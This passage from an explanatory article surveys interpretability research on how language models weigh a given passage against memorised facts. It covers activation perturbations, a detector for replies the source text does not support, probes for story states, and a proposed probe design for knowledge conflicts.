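| Test | Undisturbed | Control | Dark space shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped passages (NQ-Swap) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Generated passages (ConflictQA) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Cities, no passage | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Sports, no passage | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Celebrities, no passage | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

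Shuffling greatly reduced the model's use of the passage but barely affected its recall of facts. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the score on swapped passages fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Strengthening the dark space made both models follow the passage more often, though in Llama the benefit peaked and then declined.

Disturbing the models made the memory answer more likely, but it made an unrelated plausible name more likely by almost the same amount, so the models were not turning to memory specifically. A reply that matches memory may therefore mean that the model stopped using the passage and picked something plausible.

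The dark space also has little to do with meaning. When Kuleshova and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B a string of random tokens to repeat, disturbing the dark space cut its copying accuracy by up to 95 per cent. A random string has no meaning to understand, so the disturbance impaired the model's access to earlier text.

They built a detector for replies that the source text does not support. It combines the size of the dark part with a measure of how strongly stored knowledge is shaping the output. On three sets of long answers and summaries, it scored from 0.58 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It matched or beat most rival detectors, but testers can't rely on it to explain why a model got a particular question wrong.

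### Looking for meaning

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) comes closer to testing comprehension. Its probes look for the state of things in a story, such as whether a chest is empty or contains a key. A statement can be true, false or unknown given the story so far, and a reader needs this distinction to know when to abstain.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that the same study also changed the model's activations, using texts about beakers of coloured liquid. The researchers combined the activations from two versions of a story in a way that should represent both beakers as empty. The model then wrote next instructions that fitted two empty beakers more often than when it used the activations from either version alone. *A Philosophical Introduction* calls this evidence tentative and asks for more systematic testing.

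A tester could adapt this design to knowledge conflicts. They would train the probe on invented passages to distinguish whether a text states an answer, denies it or leaves it open, then apply it to contradicting passages on which the model replied "The Euro" or "None". If the probe labeled "The Deutsche Mark is the currency of Germany now" as "states" and the same sentence with "may be" instead of "is" as "leaves open", simple copying or a conflict detector could not easily explain the difference. The tester would still need to change the activations to learn whether the model uses the distinction.

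All these methods require access to the model's activations, and usually its weights. Kuleshova and colleagues note that their detector cannot work on closed models, so an outside tester cannot use it on GPT-5.5 or Claude. Most experiments used open models with fewer than ten billion parameters. A developer could run them on its own larger models, but would have to find the switch again, because Minder and colleagues needed a separate direction for each model family.
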